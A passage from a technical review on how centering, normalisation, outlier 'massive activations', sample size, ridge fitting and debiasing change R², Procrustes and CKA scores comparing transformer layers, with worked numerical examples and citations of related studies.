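y − xB − b = (y − ȳ) − (x − x̄)B

The right-hand side is B's error on centered data. The two fits therefore have the same best B and the same error.

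Without centering or a constant term, the total that the map has to explain also includes the mean:

‖Y‖² = ‖Y centered‖² + n‖ȳ‖²

Suppose that in both layers the mean accounts for 99 times as much squared length as the variation around it. Suppose also that the variation is at right angles to the mean, and that the second layer's variation is unrelated to the first's. A map that only turns x̄ into ȳ then leaves an error of 1% of the second layer's squared length. The uncentered R² and ν are both 0.99, and the uncentered CKA is at least 0.9999 because it squares the 99-to-1 ratio. All three scores are 0 after centering.

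Skipping centering can also make a score too low. If the old states average to zero and a layer adds the same vector to all of them, a linear map without a constant term cannot reproduce that vector. If the vector is ten times as long as a typical state, the uncentered R² is about 0.01, even though the centered R² is 1.

Real hidden states have a large shared mean. This is one form of anisotropy, meaning the states favour some directions instead of spreading evenly around the origin. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the observation to Mu and Viswanath, who found in 2018 that word vectors share a dominant mean direction and a few strong principal components. These directions reflected word frequency more than meaning. In 2019, Ethayarajh found anisotropy across the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

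*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the states of each token type in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, then measured the mean shared across types. In GPT-2, the length of this overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. A type's average typically differed from the overall mean by about 0.8 times that length in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. The mean therefore held at most about 61% of the squared length in the earlier layers and 92% at the last. The shares for individual tokens should be lower, because tokens also vary around their type's average.

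Centering removes the shift that the vectors share but not the strong principal components. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence from 2021 that the embeddings a model stores for its vocabulary are spread almost evenly around their centre, so their anisotropy is mainly a shift. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared last-token states for 169 demographic groups and found that the length of the mean vector was 95% of the average length of the states. After centering, the first principal component still accounted for 31% of the variance and the second for 20%.

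Centering also leaves differences between positions in the text. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, write each state as a sum of four parts:

state = overall mean + position effect + text effect + remainder

Mean-centering removes the overall mean but leaves the effects of token position. Song and Zhong measured these effects by dividing their largest singular value by that of the centered states. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2 and 0.14 across those of Llama 2. In GPT-2, the position effects lay close to a smooth curve in about 11 dimensions, and similar curves appeared across layers. A linear map could carry such a curve from one layer to the next, so position effects may account for part of a high score for GPT-2. Subtracting the mean at each position would remove this contribution.

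### Standardising and whitening

Standardising divides each centered feature by its standard deviation. Standardising X doesn't change R², because the regression can undo the rescaling. Standardising a feature of Y divides its squared error and its total sum of squares by the same number, so that feature's R² stays the same. But every feature of Y now has the same variance, so the overall R² becomes the plain average of the features' R² values. In the earlier worked example, this lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.75.

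Standardising can raise Procrustes similarity and CKA. The layer that triples the second feature of the square has a Procrustes similarity of ν = 0.89 and a CKA of 0.78. Standardising turns the tall rectangle back into a square and raises both scores to 1.

This works only if the stretching follows the feature axes. If the layer also rotates the rectangle by 45 degrees, both new features have the same variance, so standardising divides them by the same number and CKA stays at 0.78. Standardised scores therefore depend on the choice of axes, even though in principle the residual stream has no preferred axes.

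Copying features has a similar effect to stretching them. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that copying alone can push linear CKA towards 0, because many copies of one feature act like a single feature with a very large variance.

Whitening goes further than standardising by also removing the correlations between features. Scale the whitened matrices so that XᵀX and YᵀY are both the identity matrix. Then ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² equal d, and the singular values of XᵀY are the canonical correlations ρ₁, …, ρ_d. The three formulas reduce to

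R² = CKA = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_d²) / d

ν = (ρ₁ + … + ρ_d) / d

After both layers' activations are whitened, every invertible linear step scores 1 on least-squares R², Procrustes similarity and CKA. Kornblith and colleagues point out that whitening makes any score that ignores rotations ignore stretching too.

Like CCA, whitening has the disadvantage of weighting all directions equally. In the GPT-2 model where 8 of 768 directions held 95% of the variance, those 8 would contribute about 1% of the whitened score.

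### Removing the top principal components

Mu and Viswanath removed the mean and the top principal components from word vectors, and researchers sometimes do the same to hidden states before computing CKA. This keeps a few high-variance directions from dominating the score. But removing components from each layer separately can make two linearly related layers appear unrelated.

Suppose the old state has two uncorrelated features with variances 2 and 1, and a layer triples the second feature, making the variances 2 and 9. The top component of X is then the first feature, and the top component of Y is the second. Removing the top component from each leaves only the second feature in X and only the first in Y, so all three scores are 0 even though the layer is exactly linear.

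For R², removing components only from Y avoids this. Projecting the output of a linear map onto fewer directions gives another linear map, so an exact fit stays exact.

*LastOPD* (2026) removes individual features instead. It compares the layers of a teacher and a student model with linear CKA, then repeats the comparison without the 1% of features with the largest average magnitude in each model. In its five models, the largest feature was 32 to 83 times the median one.

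### Dividing each token by its length

Token normalisation multiplies each row of a matrix by a different number, which a linear map generally cannot reproduce. Suppose a layer triples the second feature:

| Old state | New state | Old state, normalised | New state, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.32, 0.95) |

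After normalisation, the first two tokens don't move, so a linear map that fits them must leave everything unchanged. It then gets the third token wrong. A constant term could repair the fit here, because an affine map can match any three points that don't lie on a line. Adding the opposite points (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, −1) rules this out, since all the means are then zero and the best constant is zero too. For these six tokens the scores are:

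| | R² | ν | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw states | 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Normalised states | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Normalisation lowers R² because it makes the relation between the layers nonlinear, but it raises Procrustes similarity and CKA because it hides much of the stretching. Someone who reports only CKA could therefore conclude that normalisation makes a step simpler, even though R² falls for the same tokens.

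Normalisation can also hide nonlinearity. A layer that doubles some states and triples others, depending on their content, is not linear in general. But it changes no state's direction, so X and Y are identical after normalisation and every score is 1.

A rotation with one overall rescaling keeps a score of 1 because it changes all lengths by the same factor, provided those lengths are measured from the origin of the rotation. The order of centering and normalising therefore matters. If centering comes first, normalising uses lengths measured from the mean, but the columns usually no longer average to zero afterwards and need centering again.

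### Before or after the model's own normalisation

Transformers contain a version of the same operation. RMSNorm divides a state by the root mean square of its features, which is its length divided by √d, and multiplies each feature by a learned weight. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the average of the token's own features. This is an average across a row of X, whereas mean-centering subtracts column averages. Subtracting a row average is linear, so the division is the only nonlinear part of LayerNorm.

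In the standard design that Song and Zhong describe, each block reads a normalised copy of the state, while the residual connection carries the original. Researchers can record either one, but the formula linking the state score to the update score applies only to the original states, because a normalised new state does not equal the normalised old state plus the layer's update.

Studies record activations at different points in the model. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* records the normalised inputs to both blocks, among other sites, but not the residual stream, so its CKA values are not comparable with those for whole layers. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) uses CKA to train a low-precision copy of a model. It avoids activations from before normalisation on the grounds that the scale of the residual stream and outliers from rounding strongly affect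 them.

Mixing normalised and unnormalised hidden states can distort the score for the final step. For many models, the Hugging Face Transformers library applies the model's final normalisation to the last hidden state it returns, but not to the earlier ones. The last step then includes a normalisation that no other step has, which may lower its R² for reasons unrelated to the last layer.

### Massive activations

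Outlier tokens can affect the scores more than any of these rescalings. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few features of a few tokens take values thousands of times larger than the rest. It counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was around 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2.

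These values occur in fixed places. In LLaMA2-7B they are in two of the 4,096 features, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the second layer, stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then shrink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) attributes them mainly to the feed-forward block and reports that the normalisation before it regulates their size.

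Suppose 999 tokens have states of length 1 and one outlier token has a state of length 300. The outlier's squared length is 90,000, compared with 999 for all the others together, so it accounts for 98.9% of the total squared length. Centering barely reduces this share, because the outlier moves the mean by only a thousandth of its own length. If the other states average to zero and are at right angles to the outlier, its share after centering is still 98.8%.

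Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related result for uncentered states. If M is the squared length of the first token and R is the total squared length of the others, the largest singular value σ₁ satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. In the example, one direction must hold at least 98.9% of the total, even if α is 0. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured values almost matched the bound.

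In LLaMA3 8B, removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token kept that token's length within twice that of the others. It also stopped the states from collapsing towards a single direction.

### How one token changes a score

An outlier that stays constant makes a step look more linear than it is. Suppose the layer leaves the long token unchanged and replaces the other 999 states with unrelated content of the same size. Ignoring chance correlations, the scores are:

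| Tokens included | R² | ν | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| All but the long one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outlier tokens could have contributed to the R² of 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported, because neither the centering nor the scaling in their formula limits the influence of a single token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that nearly linear transitions occur in the same middle layers where the states concentrate in one direction. A direct test would compare the scores with and without the outlier tokens.

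The update score is less affected by massive activations in the middle of the model, because an activation that stays constant from one layer to the next cancels in Y − X. But at the layers where massive activations appear or disappear, the outlier tokens account for most of the update, so the score mainly measures how well a linear map predicts those tokens' updates.

An outlier that appears during a step can lower the scores just as sharply. Suppose 1,000 tokens have 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a layer moves one typical token extremely far and leaves the other 999 unchanged. R² is then about 0.1, ν about 0.03 and CKA about 0.01. R² is the highest because a linear map can partly single out the token that moved. Singling it out may be easier in real models, since a special start token has the same state at the beginning of every text.

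### The case against CKA

Researchers working on image classifiers found these problems first. They had compared layers with CKA and found that large networks contain long blocks of layers that look almost identical. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small group of images with very large activations. These images shared a simple property, such as a blue background, that differed between networks trained from different random starting points. When they left out the 10% of images that dominated the first principal component, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of these networks leaving out 1% was enough.

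Their explanation follows from the formula for CKA. When one component holds nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the tokens' (or images') positions along those two components, and the layers' other components have little effect on the score. Cosine and RBF kernels were also sensitive to the dominant images, though the linear kernel gave the strongest blocks.

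Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied the opposite case, in which an outlier lowers CKA. They compared a set of states with a copy in which some points had moved a distance c in one direction. If a single point moves and c grows without limit, their theorem gives

CKA → (‖x‖² / average squared length) × √P / (n − 1)

where x is the original centered position of the point. P is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the states occupy. It equals the squared sum of the principal components' variances divided by the sum of their squares. With 10,000 points and P = 100, moving one typical point far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001.

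The drop also appeared with 10,000 images in a trained classifier, although the representation of a single image had to move a long way. Moving the representations of a whole class of images also sent CKA towards 0, even when a single linear classifier could still sort the original and moved versions with over 90% accuracy. In another experiment, retraining a classifier made a chart of CKA between its layers form pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot. The classifier's accuracy, originally 85.9%, stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%.

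These results are strong evidence that CKA can change when what a network does stays the same. Their implications for linearity are less clear, because moving some points and not others is not a linear map unless a linear function distinguishes the two groups exactly, so R² would often fall as well. Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and they recommend using several measures together.

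Outliers may also explain why two trained language models can score as less similar than versions of them with random weights. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5. CKA was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for the random-weight versions, while Procrustes similarity was about 0.11 and 0.95. A score based only on which items are nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models.

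Cárdenas Piepereit blames a few features with very large values, which affect trained models more. But the test used only 24 pairs of concepts, which probably inflated the scores of the untrained models too.

### Which tokens to leave out

Cárdenas Piepereit had already excluded the first token for Qwen2 and the other decoders in the study. When it was included, the averaged states of almost any two words, even unrelated ones, had a cosine similarity of about 1.000.

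Massive activations can also occur on tokens other than the first. *House of Cards* (2024) found that in Mistral-7B they occur on the first full stop if the text has no special start token. Adding a start token moves them to that token. According to Sun and colleagues, LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have them only on the first token, while LLaMA2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B also have them on punctuation and on words such as "and" or "of". It is therefore safer to identify the affected tokens by the length of their states than by their position.

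A token should be left out by deleting its row from X and Y after running the model on the full text, because massive activations are essential to the computation. When Sun and colleagues set these activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values made almost no difference, which suggests that they act as constants and carry little information about the text.

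### What the controls did in sixteen models

Gahtan and colleagues tested how much outliers and other strong directions affect CKA in their sixteen language models. They summarised each model by its effective depth D, which is lower when its layers are more alike. They then compared D with the value F that it would have if all updates were equal in size and unrelated:

gap = (F − D) / F, where F = 2L / (L + 1)

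The gap is positive when the layers are more alike than unrelated updates would make them, and negative when they are less alike. The default method averages all the token states in a passage. The controls use only the second token, normalise each token before averaging, or remove the top principal component from each layer.

| Model | Largest first-token length ratio | Default gap | Second token only | Tokens normalised | Top component removed |
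|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | +24% | +41% | +41% | +39% |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | +21% | +33% | +42% | +35% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | −17% | +42% | +34% | +31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5 | +31% | +16% | +44% | +38% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | +41% | +35% | +41% | +36% |
| Pythia-70M | 10 | +28% | −7% | +30% | +20% |

The length ratio compares the first token with the others at the layer where the difference is largest. Gemma-3-12B was the only one of the sixteen models with a negative gap by default. Normalising the tokens made its gap positive and lowered its effective depth from 2.29 to about 1.29. The other fifteen gaps were also positive after normalisation, and all sixteen were positive after removing the top component. The high similarity between layers therefore does not depend on tokens with long vectors or on a single dominant direction.

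In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the layers looked less alike with the default method than with the normalised version. Scores in the 1,000-token example were inflated instead, but the two results are compatible because effective depth includes pairs of distant layers, and massive activations may be present in one layer of a pair and absent from the other. The controls therefore don't show whether the CKA of a single step would rise or fall.

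Averaging the token states in each passage also changes the effect of the first token. Llama's tokenizer puts the same start token at the beginning of every passage, and that token can attend only to itself, so its state is the same in every passage. Averaging divides this state by the number of tokens in the passage. If all passages were equally long, centering would remove the start token's contribution. Otherwise, the start token adds a component that depends only on passage length.

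The length ratio is a poor predictor of how much a control changes the results. Token normalisation changed Gemma's gap by 51 percentage points and Llama's by 17, although Llama's ratio was almost 30 times as large. The ratio describes only the first token at the most extreme layer.

Taking only the second token is harder to interpret than the other controls, because it replaces a whole passage with one token with almost no context. This control halved the gap in Qwen3.5-27B, even though the first token's vector in that model is never more than 3.5 times as long as the others. Gahtan and colleagues treat the controls as sensitivity checks and keep the default as their main measurement.

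They also tested whether Gemma's extra normalisation steps cause its negative gap. Gemma normalises the queries and keys, the vectors from which attention computes its weights. Switching this off in the trained 12B model widened the negative gap from −17% to −47%, so the step seems to limit the gap rather than cause it. A 4B version with random weights had a gap of +44%, and its first token's vector was no longer than those of the other tokens. A 270-million-parameter version still had a gap of +41% after a short training run, so the negative gap probably depends on model size or longer training.

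## How do sample size and the fitting method change the scores?

A straight line passes exactly through any two points, even if the two quantities plotted are unrelated. Similarly, a least-squares map with 4,096 features can closely fit thousands of tokens because it has 16.8 million adjustable numbers. Part of a score can therefore come from the map fitting the particular tokens in the sample. The size of this part depends on the number of tokens n, the number of features d, and the fitting method.

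### What two unrelated layers score

Suppose every entry of X and Y is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, so the old states contain no information about the new ones. R², CKA and the Procrustes similarity ν would all be 0 with unlimited tokens, but they are nonzero with a finite sample.

Each feature of Y is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and centering leaves n − 1 dimensions. A linear map can only produce combinations of the d columns of X, which span d of those dimensions. Since each feature of Y points in a random direction, the map can fit an average share d/(n − 1) of its squared length. In-sample R², computed on the same tokens as the fit, is therefore about d/n. If n is no larger than d and the rows of X are linearly independent, the columns span the whole space and R² is 1 for any Y.

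For CKA, each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n products that average zero, so its expected square is n, and ‖XᵀY‖² is about nd². XᵀX has d diagonal entries close to n and about d² other entries whose expected square is n, so ‖XᵀX‖² is about dn(n + d). The same holds for Y. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* gives a formula that also covers layers of different widths. For equal widths, it differs from this one only by an extra 1 in the denominator.

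For ν, suppose n is much larger than d. XᵀY/√n then behaves like a d × d matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, whose singular values average 8/(3π) × √d, or about 0.85√d. Adding up d of them and dividing by ‖X‖‖Y‖, which is about nd, gives

ν ≈ 0.85 √(d/n)

The same constant follows from a theorem about the Procrustes distance, proved in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023).

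| Tokens n | Features d | In-sample R² | CKA | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 4,096 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,096 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.05 |

Gahtan and colleagues simulated independent Gaussian layers with the sizes in the first row and measured a CKA of 0.093, as the formula predicts.

Doubling the number of tokens roughly halves the chance level of R² and CKA, but halving the chance level of ν requires four times as many tokens. With very few tokens, all three scores approach 1 because, in a space with many dimensions, the vectors of unrelated tokens have nearly equal lengths and lie nearly at right angles to one another, so they form nearly the same shape at every layer.

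### Inflation in real layers

The states of real layers are related, and fitting and scoring a map on the same tokens inflates the score less when the true score is high. If the errors of the best linear map don't depend on the old state, in-sample fitting multiplies the unexplained share of the variance by about 1 − d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens and 4,096 features, this factor is 0.59. For a layer with a true update score of 0.2 and a true state score of 0.992, the in-sample update score rises to 0.53 and the state score only to 0.995.

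Razzhigaev and colleagues' formula fits and scores the linear map on the same tokens. If n was well above d, reusing the tokens can hardly explain why their state scores are near 1, but it could have raised their update scores noticeably.

CKA inflates less than the table suggests when a few directions hold most of the variance. Its chance level is then about P/(n + P), where P is the participation ratio (the effective number of directions). In the GPT-2 model where 8 of 768 directions held 95% of the variance, P is at most about 9, so 10,000 tokens would give a chance CKA below 0.001. The chance level of R² would still be 0.08, because a regression can use any direction of X, no matter how little variance it has.

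### Held-out tokens and ridge regression

The usual remedy is to fit the map on some tokens and compute R² on others. This removes the inflation, but the held-out score is usually lower than the best map's R², because the fitted map partly fits chance patterns in the training tokens. For Gaussian states, its error on new tokens is about n/(n − d) times that of the best map, where n is the number of training tokens.

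Suppose the true R² is 0.95 and d is 4,096. With 5,000 training tokens, the in-sample score is about 0.99 and the held-out score about 0.72. With 100,000 tokens, the scores are 0.952 and 0.948. A large gap between the two scores means the sample is too small. The true value usually lies between them.

Held-out R² can also be negative, which does not by itself indicate strong nonlinearity. Whipp found a median R² of −0.21 across output features in a deep feed-forward block of TinyLlama with 2,048 features. A feature with no linear relation to the input would score about −0.21 if the map were fitted on 12,000 tokens, the low end of the study's range.

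Ridge regression reduces overfitting by adding a penalty k‖B‖² to the squared error. The solution becomes

B = (XᵀX + kI)⁻¹XᵀY

Ridge regression with penalty k multiplies the least-squares coefficients along each principal component of X by λᵢ/(λᵢ + k), where λᵢ is n times the variance along that component. The coefficients hardly change for high-variance components, but they are halved where λᵢ = k, which leaves a quarter of that component's contribution unexplained if the step is exactly linear. Ridge regression can therefore make a linear step look slightly nonlinear, even though it can also raise the held-out score. Choosing k on the scoring tokens would inflate the score again, so this choice needs a third set of tokens.

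With ridge regression, the score also depends on the choice of target. If the researcher fits the new state directly, the penalty pulls the map towards zero, so even a layer that just copies its input gets a score below 1. If the researcher fits the update and then adds the old state back, the penalty pulls the map towards copying the input, and the same layer gets a score of 1. The second approach also preserves the exact formula linking the state score to the update score, because both scores then use the same errors.

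### Removing the bias from CKA and ν

The chance level of CKA comes from the diagonals of the similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each diagonal entry is a token's dot product with itself, so it is positive even when the layers are unrelated. For unrelated Gaussian layers, the n products of matching diagonal entries add up to about nd², which is the entire expected numerator because the off-diagonal products average zero.

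Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero and adjusts the centering to account for the missing entries. It subtracts the row sum and column sum, each divided by n − 2, from each off-diagonal entry, then adds back the matrix total divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). It uses these centered matrices in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator. The resulting score averages about 0 for unrelated layers and can be slightly negative.

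*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared ordinary and debiased CKA on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows. One matrix had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose steeply as the second matrix gained columns (its formula predicts about 0.71 at 250,000), while debiased CKA stayed near 0.

Debiasing can also help with outlier tokens. In the earlier example, one unchanged token with a very long state vector raised CKA to 0.9999, although the other 999 states were unrelated. Debiased CKA would be close to 0 there, because it leaves out each token's similarity to itself, and the outlier is similar only to itself. This would not hold if the other tokens' states varied along the outlier's direction.

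For highly similar layers, debiasing should change CKA little, since both versions equal 1 when two layers are identical. Gahtan and colleagues compared the two versions on seven language models and found that the ratio of effective depth to number of layers differed by at most 0.002. For a 32-layer model with a ratio of 0.037, a change of 0.002 corresponds to a change of about 0.045 in the weighted average CKA. The result supports using ordinary CKA for their broad comparison of models, but it doesn't establish that the CKA of a single step is accurate to 0.002.

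Pospisil and colleagues attribute the bias of ν to the rotation overfitting accidental correlations in the sample. They estimate the sum of the singular values of the true cross-covariance matrix from unbiased quantities, and let the user reduce bias by accepting more variance. A simpler option is to fit the rotation on some tokens and compute the cosine similarity between XQ and Y on others. This similarity averages 0 for unrelated layers.

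### Shuffled tokens as a baseline

A researcher can also measure the chance level directly by shuffling the rows of Y and computing the score again. Shuffling keeps each layer's own geometry but destroys the pairing between old and new states. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a procedure for any similarity score:

1. Shuffle the rows many times (they use 200 shuffles) and compute the score each time.
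2. Sort these scores together with the real one, and take as the threshold τ the value at the 95% point.
3. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

With a threshold of 0.10, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.94. A perfect score stays at 1. The procedure closely matched the existing correction for CKA on simulated data, and it needs no separate formula for each variant of Procrustes similarity.

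The correction matters most when models differ in width but share the same sample. Gröger and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 image–text pairs, with 0.19 to 8 features per pair. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, which also corrected for picking the best-matching pair of layers. The same problem arises when comparing the linearity of a narrow and a wide model on the same number of tokens.

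Adjacent layers easily score above a shuffled baseline, because the residual connection guarantees that they are related. It is more informative to shuffle the updates Y − X, which gives the chance level of the update score.

### Neighbouring tokens are not independent

The formulas above assume that tokens are drawn independently, but tokens in the same passage share a topic and much of their context. A hundred thousand tokens from a few hundred passages therefore contain less information than the same number of independent tokens.

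If two layers are unrelated, but every feature in each layer has a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens, 0.8² between tokens two apart, and so on, the chance level of CKA equals that of a sample of independent tokens about 4.6 times smaller. With 100,000 tokens and 4,096 features, this raises chance CKA from 0.039 to 0.16. Shuffling individual tokens would give a baseline of only about 0.03, because it destroys the correlation between neighbours as well as the pairing between layers.

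Gröger and colleagues note that when samples are grouped, shuffles must be restricted to preserve the dependence between them. For text, this could mean swapping whole passages. If the passages are the same length, each token keeps its position, so the baseline also includes any similarity due to position alone.

Held-out scores can also be inflated if tokens are split at random, because neighbouring tokens with almost the same context end up in both the fitting and test sets. Whipp avoided most of this by holding out contiguous stretches of text. *Jump to Conclusions* used only one random token from each sentence, which makes the tokens closer to independent but requires far more text.

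### The token counts in MLLM-Microscope

Mussabayev and Mussabayev scored 1,563 text tokens and 21,964 image tokens separately. The tokens came from only 16 school science questions, and they used the same tokens for fitting and scoring.

Even if one fit used all the text tokens, there would be fewer of them than the 4,096 features, so the text scores don't measure linearity. The paper describes OmniFusion's text curve as jagged, but if the rows were independent, the fit would be exact and the curve would be flat at 1. Dips below 1 could come from repeated rows, such as two occurrences of a word before the first layer, or from numerical error, since both models ran in half precision.

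The image scores depend on whether each example is fitted separately or all examples are pooled into one fit, which the paper leaves unclear. It defines the matrices as containing the tokens "in the input sequence", which suggests a separate fit for each example. But it also describes collecting the tokens from each sequence into one tensor for text and one for images, which could mean a single pooled fit.

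- If a single fit used all 21,964 image tokens, its chance level would be about 0.19. A score near 1 would then be real evidence of a good linear fit, though somewhat inflated.
- If each example had its own fit, the average fit would have about 1,370 image tokens, again fewer than the number of features.

It is also unclear whether the totals are for each model or for both combined. If they are combined, at least one model had at most 10,982 image tokens, and even a pooled fit for that model would have a chance level of at least 0.37.

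### When a trained map falls short of the exact one

Overfitting makes a step look more linear than it is, but a poorly fitted map can make it look much less linear than it is. Whipp trained a linear map to imitate the second feed-forward block of GPT-2. After 3,000 training steps, the map had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution scored 0.95 on the same block. The trained map needed roughly 50,000 steps to match that score.

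The cause is ill-conditioning, meaning that the inputs vary far more in some directions than in others. Here the largest variance was about 30 million times the smallest. In plain gradient descent, the direction with the most variance limits the step size, since larger steps would overshoot there. With a step size that suits that direction, 3,000 steps reduce the error along a direction with a thousandth of the variance to about 5% of its initial value, but leave 74% of the error along a direction with a ten-thousandth of the variance.

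Stopping training early therefore acts much like a ridge penalty, though the researcher may not know it has this effect. It could have made the cosine-based scores too low when Zhao and colleagues trained linear maps on BERT. Their check on a small digit classifier doesn't rule this out, because that network's inputs may have been much better conditioned.

The exact solution can also be inaccurate when computed in 32-bit precision. Inverting a matrix with a condition number of 30 million can lose more than seven significant digits, about as many as a 32-bit floating-point number holds. Computing in 64-bit precision leaves a comfortable margin.

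### Stability across samples and texts

Whipp also measured how much the exact scores depend on the data by splitting the text into five contiguous parts and holding out each in turn. The standard deviation of a block's score over the five held-out parts averaged 0.024 across 36 blocks and was at most 0.062.

These figures probably understate the uncertainty for some blocks. The eleventh feed-forward block of GPT-2 scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 in a run with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 ± 0.06 in the five-part test. A standard deviation of 0.06 is too small to explain these differences. The third block, by contrast, scored 0.996 in both the survey and the five-part test.

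The pattern across blocks was more stable across texts than the individual scores were. Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and compared each model's 12 scores with those from Wikipedia text. The correlations ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. Block scores changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, although one changed by about 0.20. All three texts were in English, so the result may not extend to other languages or to code.

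A score can be stable across samples and still be biased. When Gahtan and colleagues resampled their passages 100 times, the 95% intervals for effective depth divided by the number of layers were at most 0.0003 wide. But every resample has the same ratio of features to passages, so a chance contribution to CKA would appear in all of them. For the same reason, two unrelated layers with 10,000 tokens and 1,024 features would have an in-sample R² of about 0.10 on each new sample.

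## Why do the scores rank layers differently?

Two scores can rank the same layers in opposite order even with unlimited tokens and no outliers. This happens mainly because the scores allow different maps from the old states to the new ones and give different weights to the directions along which the states vary. Three artificial layers illustrate each cause.

### Three layers, three orders

All three layers receive uncorrelated features. The scores below are population values, which a measured score approaches as the number of tokens grows.

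The stretching layer receives two features of variance 1 and multiplies the second by 5, so the new variances are 1 and 25. A linear map does this exactly, so R² is 1. The other scores are

ν² = (1 + 5)² / (2 × 26) = 0.69

CKA = (1² + 5²) / √(2 × (1² + 25²)) = 0.73

The noisy-rotation layer receives the same two features, rotates them by some angle, and adds independent noise of variance 0.25 to each. Each new feature has a variance of 1.25, of which 1 comes from the old state, so R² is 1/1.25, or 0.80. The other scores are

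ν² = (1 + 1)² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.80

CKA = (1² + 1²) / √(2 × (1.25² + 1.25²)) = 0.80

The replacing layer receives one feature of variance 100 and fifty of variance 1. It keeps the large feature and replaces the fifty small ones with fresh noise of the same variance:

R² = 100 / 150 = 0.67

ν² = (100 / 150)² = 0.44

CKA = 100² / (100² + 50 × 1²) = 0.995

| Layer | R² | ν² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching | 1.00 (first) | 0.69 (second) | 0.73 (third) |
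| Noisy rotation | 0.80 (second) | 0.80 (first) | 0.80 (second) |
| Replacing | 0.67 (third) | 0.44 (third) | 0.995 (first) |

The three scores give three different orders, and those of R² and CKA are exact opposites.

R² and ν² disagree about the stretching layer because R² allows any linear map, while ν² allows only a rotation with one overall rescaling, which has to multiply both features by the same number. The best single number is 3, which is too large by 2 for the first feature and too small by 2 for the second, leaving 8/26 of the variance unexplained. The noisy rotation gets the same score on both measures because its predictable part is already a rotation.

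The same restriction to a rotation lowers the replacing layer's score from 0.67 to 0.44. The best linear map sets the fifty small features to zero, since they no longer predict anything. A rotation cannot shrink some features and keep others, so all fifty stay in the prediction and add error.

R² and CKA disagree about the replacing layer because they weight the same squared correlations differently, as the formulas of Kornblith and colleagues show. Here those correlations are 1 for the large feature and 0 for the fifty others. CCA weights all 51 equally and gives 1/51, or about 0.02. R² weights them by variance and gives 0.67. CKA weights them by the product of their variances before and after the layer and gives 0.995.

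These rankings depend on the sizes chosen. If the stretching layer only doubled its second feature, its ν² would be 0.90 and its CKA 0.86, both higher than the noisy rotation's. The noisy rotation ranks first on ν² only when the stretch factor exceeds 3, and on CKA only when it exceeds about 2.6. Lowering the replacing layer's high CKA takes a much larger change. The layer would have to replace 2,500 small features before its CKA fell to 0.80, and its R² would then be 0.04.

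Agreement among the scores can be just as fragile. The noisy rotation scores 0.80 on R², ν² and CKA because its noise has the same shape as the old state. If all the noise went into one of the two directions, R² and ν² would stay at 0.80 but CKA would fall to 0.78. The drop is small with two features but can be very large with thousands.

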